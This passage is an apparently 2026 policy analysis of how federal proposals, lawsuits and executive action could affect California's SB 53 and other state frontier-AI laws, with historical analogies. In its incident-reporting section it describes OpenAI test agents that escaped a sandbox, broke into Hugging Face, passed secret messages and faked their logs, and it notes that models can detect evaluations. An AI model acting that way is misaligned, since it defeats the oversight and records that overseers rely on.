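The FRONTIER Act would displace California's mild disclosure duties, but its list of preempted subjects omits the much stricter measures that Governor Newsom's experts proposed after the Hugging Face hack. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal scheme, because the bill would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill makes that procedure the only one available to federal officials, but it does not mention state officials. If Congress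 wants to reserve such decisions for federal officials, it should say so in the statute.

In some ways the bill is stricter than the laws it would replace. Under the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), any loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. A developer could owe $1 million for each day of a violation and $10 million for each day it defies an emergency order.

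State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties. But a suit by the US attorney general would pause a state's suit over the same violations, at least when they involve the rules on independent assessment. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and leave it pending, though a judge might notice.

The narrower bill won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

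### The Senate, Anthropic and the next Congress

Cruz negotiated a separate bill in the Senate with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account of the draft based on aides and a lobbyist. Developers would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of unsafe models. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a duty of care. The draft would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published its text as of mid-September, so it is unclear which ones.

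Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until the new wording appears, it is unclear which state duties would survive. In an earlier policy document, the company had argued that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

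None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. The FRONTIER Act went to committee in July and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so Cruz and Thune will no longer set the Senate's agenda.

Trahan has already changed her position. On 19 November 2026 she called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would answer Carson's objection about a ceiling, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want, and Trump could veto it.

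It is also hard to apply. The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. California defines it as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over that period would have the heavier duties under the federal rule but not under California's. An established company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI would have them only in California. Neither rule is plainly more protective, so Congress would have to decide who makes the comparison, and whether to compare whole laws or single duties.

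### Why companies ask for federal regulation

Companies that dislike regulation sometimes ask Congress for it once enough states have acted. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) explains the first federal air pollution laws of the 1960s this way. Environmental groups were still poorly organised, but carmakers and coal producers preferred a single federal law to state and local rules that were becoming stricter and less consistent.

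Suppose a federal rule would cost a company $10 million a year and each state's version costs $2 million. The company will oppose the federal rule when three states regulate but support it when six do, as long as it replaces the state rules. DeShazo and Freeman (2007) applied similar reasoning to climate policy in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, arguing that state action affects both when companies want a federal law and what kind they want.

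The theory fits AI fairly well. Most large developers opposed SB 1047 when it would have been the only such law. By late 2026, with three state laws enacted, OpenAI was praising "reverse federalism" and Anthropic was drafting a federal bill. The theory is less able to explain why OpenAI asked California to make its law stricter, or why Anthropic wanted narrow preemption. Both companies may care about safety or their reputations as well as compliance costs.

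The theory also explains demand for a federal law better than it predicts whether Congress will pass one. Congress still has not replaced Illinois's biometric law, which exposed companies to far larger losses than SB 53 does. In September 2026, McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick path to a law (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

Car emissions law is a model for a possible compromise. When Congress preempted state emission standards for new cars in 1967, it let California seek permission to keep stricter ones. A similar exception for one state's AI law would leave companies with at most two sets of rules and still let that state try stronger ones.

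### What the president can do without Congress

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to pursue a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state.

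The order also told two other agencies to look for ways to preempt state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, had to explain when that law overrides state AI rules. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. This is the part of the order that most directly threatens SB 53.

Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reported for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up the Task Force on 9 January. The Commerce Department had not published its list, so the Federal Communications Commission could not begin.

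The order does not itself preempt state law, because only federal law can do that. The Supreme Court explained this in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), which Tennessee's attorney general cited in his opinion on weather modification. Kansas had prosecuted three people for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs. The defendants argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal control of immigration. The Court held, five to four, that a conflict must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, not from the enforcement priorities of federal officers.

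Federal agencies can preempt state law, but only through rules that Congress has authorised them to make. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 1 July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt Colorado's AI Act and similar laws wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Taken literally, this is hardly controversial, because a valid federal scheme preempts any state law that conflicts with it. The dispute is over whether such a conflict exists, and a policy statement cannot create one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

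Congress put aviation safety under federal control and created an agency to run it decades before states regulated drones, so a judge could strike down Newton's drone flight rules because they conflicted with federal ones. No comparable federal statute governs the safety of frontier models, and no agency has general authority over them, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with. The FRONTIER Act would change this by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for safety frameworks and license the organisations that assess developers.

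Withholding federal money may deter state laws more effectively than claiming preemption. A state that expects to lose broadband grants may drop a bill that no court would strike down, the kind of coercion Shipan and Volden describe. But Congress decides what federal grants are for, so a state that lost money could argue that the president had added a condition Congress never approved.

### The White House Accord

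In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

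The Accord does not preempt state law, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation. Signing it does not give a company a defence for breaking state law. It may still weaken the political case for new state laws, because legislators who hear that companies have already hired auditors may see less need to require audits.

State law could also make the Accord's promises more binding. If a developer includes its commitment to outside audits in its safety framework, SB 53 requires it to keep that commitment or publicly justify a change. SB 53 also lets California officials accept a federal standard for incident reports, whether it is a law or a guidance document, but the Accord would first have to lead to such a standard.

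### Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department's Task Force had its first success in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. That day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

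Jung counts this as a victory for the Task Force, and companies did escape the original act. But no judge decided whether the act was constitutional. Colorado's legislators had already postponed it once because of doubts about it, so they might have rewritten it anyway. Jung thinks lawsuits are a poor substitute for a federal statute because each deals with only one law, and because the Justice Department will find it harder to sue without a company as the main plaintiff.

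The case is also a weak guide to the frontier laws. The law firm Akerman argues that Colorado tried to tell developers what their models should say or do, but it compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks and lets the public judge them.

Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into realistic nude images, and set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued to challenge the ban on 27 July 2026, almost three months after the state enacted it and days before it took effect. On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violated free speech, and xAI has appealed.

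A company that asked a court to suspend SB 53 now would have the same problem with delay, because the law has been in force since January 2026. It could still ask the court to strike the law down after a full trial, but it would have to comply in the meantime. New York and Illinois enacted their laws months ago, so a request to block them just before they take effect in January 2027 might fail for the same reason.

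### Do disclosure duties violate free speech?

The most serious threat to the frontier laws comes from a case about a different statute. In December 2025 xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data law, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak. A federal judge refused to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

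The outcome depends largely on how closely the judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, under which the state must show that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The trial judge used an intermediate test, which requires an important state interest and a law that reasonably fits it. California and its allies want the most lenient test, which courts generally apply when a law requires sellers to disclose plain facts about a product. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Some of xAI's opponents describe such a ruling as unlikely but very damaging.

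The best argument against the frontier laws is that a safety framework requires a developer to give opinions on disputed questions. The developer must explain publicly which catastrophes it considers possible, how likely they are and what it would do about them, even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and extremism, because the reports would have forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.

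The same court drew a similar line on 9 November 2026 in a case about climate disclosures. It let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it held that the requirements to report indirect emissions from suppliers and customers and to publish reports on the company's financial risks from climate change probably violate the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

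Incident reports look fairly safe because they describe past events involving the developer's own model, much as emissions reports describe a company's own pollution. Published risk assessments look more vulnerable because they are closer to the climate-risk reports. A court could therefore strike down the duty to publish a framework and leave the duty to report incidents in place.

States have a reasonable reply. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety practices and describe them in their own words, and a developer may write that it considers a catastrophe very unlikely. A framework mostly covers how the company tests and protects its own product, whereas a retailer writing a climate-risk report may have to predict the effects of other people's emissions. Governments also routinely require companies to assess dangers. Drug makers, for example, must submit evidence about side effects,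 and few judges would want to question that requirement.

This reply seems stronger for reports that go only to the state, such as SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Legislators who worry about a First Amendment challenge could move the most speculative material into such reports. But outside researchers could then no longer check that material, and California would need more staff to check it.

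xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property by exposing trade secrets. The research institute LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published rather general summaries under that law. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that it must reveal anything valuable. The argument is weaker still against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

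A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. The three states' laws are so similar, though, that if California lost, companies could use the same arguments against the other two.

### Do the laws burden interstate commerce too much?

The Task Force also has instructions to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Since *Ross*, the pork case, a company cannot win simply by showing that California's law affects the company's conduct elsewhere. The frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so much of the cost of SB 53 falls on companies that can lobby the state's legislature and employ its voters. California's pork rule, by contrast, put most of the cost on farmers in other states.

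The law in *Ross* applied to pork sold in California, but challengers can point out that SB 53 also covers how a developer manages models it uses only internally. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas, uses it there for its own research and sells nothing to Californians. If California demanded the company's safety framework, the company could argue that the state was regulating activity with no real connection to California. None of the leading developers is in this position, because they all want Californian customers.

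A court would struggle to weigh burdens against benefits under the *Pike* test. Writing a framework costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The benefit is a slightly lower chance of a disaster that has never happened, which a judge has no good way to measure. This uncertainty favours the states, because challengers must show that the burden is clearly excessive.

If states began to control the models themselves, a California order to shut down a model could cut off users in the other 49 states, and two states might demand incompatible safeguards in the same product. A developer would then have the kind of complaint that *Ross* left open.

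Congress could remove this risk too, because it can authorise states to burden interstate commerce if it does so clearly. A federal law that expressly preserved stronger state AI laws, as Trahan now proposes, could protect them from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, but not from First Amendment challenges, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states.

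## How closely do the four technologies resemble frontier AI?

None of the four technologies resembles frontier AI in every way that matters, so the best comparison depends on the question. Companies' use of facial recognition is the best guide to how an active industry responds to paperwork duties. Weather modification is more useful for predicting what happens to reports that nobody checks, and drones are more useful for predicting what difference a federal regulator would make. Cloning is the least useful comparison because almost nobody was trying to clone a child.

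| | Weather modification | Human cloning | Drones | Facial recognition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone doing it? | Yes in the West, hardly at all in states with bans | Only embryo research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many actors? | Few | Almost none | Over a million registered drones | Many companies and police departments | A handful of large developers |
| Are they in the state? | Not always; aircraft can fly in | Rarely | Usually | Usually | Mostly in California |
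| Can officials measure the legal trigger? | Not if it is "express purpose" | Depends on the definition | Location yes, intent to spy no | Mostly | Training compute yes, deception no |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Rarely | Not without an inspection | Sometimes | Missing consent forms yes, police searches no | Missing documents yes, incidents rarely |
| Who could suffer? | Farmers and neighbours | The woman and the child | People nearby | People scanned or wrongly arrested | Possibly very many people, in any state |
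| Does a federal agency govern it? | No; NOAA only collects reports | The FDA claimed authority | Yes, the FAA | No | No |

California has an advantage over the states that banned weather modification, because the industry it regulates is already there. According to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. Frontier AI also has so few large developers that one official could read all their safety frameworks, whereas nobody could review every drone flight.

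The frontier laws also have a clearer trigger than the weather bans. To enforce a ban on releases with the "express purpose" of changing the weather, a prosecutor has to prove intent. The trigger in the frontier laws is training compute. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, that a developer can estimate this compute before training starts. The developer therefore knows in advance whether the law will apply.

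But compute is only a rough measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold. "Express purpose," by contrast, describes exactly what legislators object to, but officials can't observe it.

Outsiders can read what a developer has published to check whether it has met some of its duties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's safety framework with its release of a coding model and alleged that the company had left out safeguards the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). In September the group alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

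These allegations resemble the Illinois biometric cases, in which a missing consent form was enough to prove a violation. But an Illinois worker could sue over the missing form, while the Midas Project can only try to persuade California's attorney general to act.

### A duty to report within 15 days

Outsiders can detect a missing document more easily than an incident. Suppose a state required everyone in the table to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, as SB 53 requires of AI developers.

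A cloud seeder would have trouble knowing which harms to report. If a flood followed a flight, the operator would probably blame the storm, and would probably be right, so a duty to report harm "caused by seeding" would produce few reports. A better rule would require operators to report an event that anyone can check, such as more than 10 centimetres of rain in the target area within two days. If the state funded the work, officials could then compare the reports with rain gauges and permits.

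A cloning laboratory that reported its work in a state with a ban would be confessing to a crime. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a gambler could refuse to register with the government because registering would have helped prosecutors convict him. Individual scientists have this protection, though companies don't. A reporting duty would suit legal embryo research better, where a laboratory might have to report keeping an embryo past a 14-day limit. Officials would also need the power to verify reports, since Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby and never proved it.

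Drone accidents are the easiest to define. An FAA rule gives commercial pilots of small drones ten days to report an accident that seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A pilot can usually see whether any of these has happened. But the FAA considers flight safety a federal matter, so a state that copied the rule would risk preemption. A state could require reports of illegal spying with less risk of preemption, but the people doing the spying would not report themselves.

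The most obvious serious incident a police face search can cause is the arrest of the wrong person. The police may not discover their mistake for months, and they have a reason not to look for it. The state could instead start the 15-day period when a prosecutor or judge drops charges against someone police identified through a face search. Court records would then provide an independent check. That check would fail if police hid the search, so it would depend on rules like those in Montana and Maryland that require police to tell defendants about it.

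An AI developer has better records than users of the four technologies, because its computers can log what its agents do. But the developer may not read the logs in time, and the logs may be wrong. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the 2026 intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Outside investigators later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

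SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, counted from "discovering the critical safety incident", in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A developer that noticed something odd in May but did not work out what it was until July could argue that the 15 days started in July, so the rule rewards slow investigation. If the law had covered any break-in at another company, OpenAI would have had to report by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after it publicly admitted responsibility.

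The law does not cover every break-in. If an incident has hurt nobody, it must be reported only if somebody establishes that a model deceived its developer and that the risk of catastrophe has risen. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that the law should not require anyone to know these things beforehand, because a report is supposed to help officials find them out.

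The timing of the OpenAI investigation supports this objection. On 10 August a state emergency official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the outside investigators published their findings about the faked logs, which are evidence of deception. Officials had therefore reached their conclusion without some of the most relevant evidence, although the hack might still not have qualified, because deception alone is not enough.

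### Why four cases prove little

Anyone who chooses cases after seeing the results can find a precedent for almost any prediction. They could cite the weather bans to argue that state technology laws are symbolic, or the White Castle case to argue that they are ruinous.

Even a random sample of four technologies would be too small to establish a general rule. If a pattern held for only 47 percent of the technologies that states regulate, four chosen at random would all fit it about one time in twenty (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). These four were not chosen at random, and the laws within each case were not independent, because legislators copied one another's bills.

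The cases also come from different periods and political conflicts. In 1965, Maryland's legislators were trying to calm a dispute between farmers and fruit growers. Votes on cloning reflected disagreements about embryos. Republicans led most of the recent push to ban weather modification, while all three states with frontier-AI laws passed them under Democratic governors. A state's politics may therefore predict its AI policy better than any resemblance between AI and an older technology.

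These are good reasons not to use the cases to estimate how often state laws succeed. They weaken conclusions about how a law can fail less. For example, the neglected federal weather modification reports are a good reason to ask whether California checks its AI incident reports, even if the two technologies have nothing else in common.

The four cases also leave out state policies that worked better, such as data-breach notification laws and California's vehicle-emission standards. Adding these is useful, but picking them because they succeeded is again choosing cases by their results.

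### Data-breach notification

In 2002 California passed a law, effective July 2003, requiring businesses to tell residents when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data without permission. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After an outcry, it also notified more than 100,000 people elsewhere. Other states soon copied the law, and by 2018 all fifty had one, though there was still no general federal statute.

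Economists at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2011 that data breach disclosure laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. That benefit is modest, but no one has evidence as good that the cloning or weather bans helped.

Breach notification laws have a much simpler trigger than SB 53. A company generally has to notify people when someone steals their personal data, even if nobody has lost money. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable in its own right only if it results in death or injury. If California treated stolen weights like stolen personal data, developers would have to report the theft even if it killed or injured no one.

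People who receive a breach notice can also act on it, for example by freezing their credit. California's attorney general publishes notices of larger breaches, so customers and journalists can see which companies had them. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state, and its annual summary will not identify the models involved (Johnson 2025). Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed report could help attackers, but it means that most of the pressure on developers has to come from the state.

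Breach notices are an imperfect model for catastrophic risk. They help people respond after a loss, but there may be no useful response to a catastrophe. They have also become so common that many people ignore them. A broader AI reporting duty could have the same problem if officials received hundreds of trivial reports.

### Vehicle emissions

California began limiting pollution from car exhaust in the 1960s and, with federal permission, has kept its standards stricter than the federal ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards but not write their own. New cars now emit roughly 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did, though much of that reduction is due to federal standards.

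California's regulation of car pollution was much more demanding than SB 53. The state limited the pollution itself, which its engineers could measure, and required manufacturers to get approval before selling a car. No comparable instrument measures how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

Companies can cheat even a measurable standard. Researchers at West Virginia University found that some Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. California and federal regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in 2015 it admitted that its software could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. AI models present a similar difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect an evaluation. Regulators caught Volkswagen because researchers had tested the cars on the road and the state had the expertise to follow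 up.

California's special status has also never been secure. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling federal permission for three of the state's vehicle rules, and California sued. A similar exemption for state AI laws would depend on continued support in Congress.

### How the California Report used history

Bommasani and colleagues based part of their advice on three main historical cases: internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels. They chose moments when regulation might have changed what happened.

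They conclude from their internet case that safety is easier to build in at the start. The case includes the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student wrote to count connected computers. The worm spread beyond his control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security years earlier, but designers had built the early network for a small group of users who trusted one another.

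Tobacco companies had their own evidence that smoking was harmful but publicly emphasised doubt. They also lobbied against strong warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets. Weaker federal rules then preempted tougher state ones. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues inferred that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks and have outsiders verify it.

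SB 53 followed the advice on disclosure but did not require outside verification, even though the fossil fuel case was mainly an argument for verification. Illinois came closer to following the advice by requiring audits.

The report acknowledges that these comparisons have limits. It does not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. It gives three short examples of regulation that worked (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) but notes that these are easier to regulate within a state's borders than computing is.

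The selection of cases still favours early action. In all three main cases, governments acted too late or too weakly, and none of the shorter examples describes early regulation that proved mistaken. A legislator who read only these cases would not learn that a hurried law can repeal a working permit system, as Louisiana's weather ban did, or expose a restaurant chain to billions of dollars in damages.

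The internet case may also make early choices look more permanent than they are. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions about SB 53 to shape its approach for years, but a legislature can amend a definition far more easily than engineers can replace the protocols that every connected computer uses. California has amended its breach-notification law several times to cover more kinds of information, as Bommasani and colleagues themselves mention in a footnote.

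That history bears on one of their most consequential recommendations, which was to start with a narrow list of reportable AI incidents. Broad criteria in other fields had sometimes produced so many trivial reports that the useful ones were hard to find. Officials would then review the reports regularly and widen the list, perhaps without waiting for new legislation. SB 53 has a narrow list but gives no agency the power to widen it. Reviewing the reports also would not have revealed the gap that the OpenAI hack exposed, because the hack did not have to be reported.
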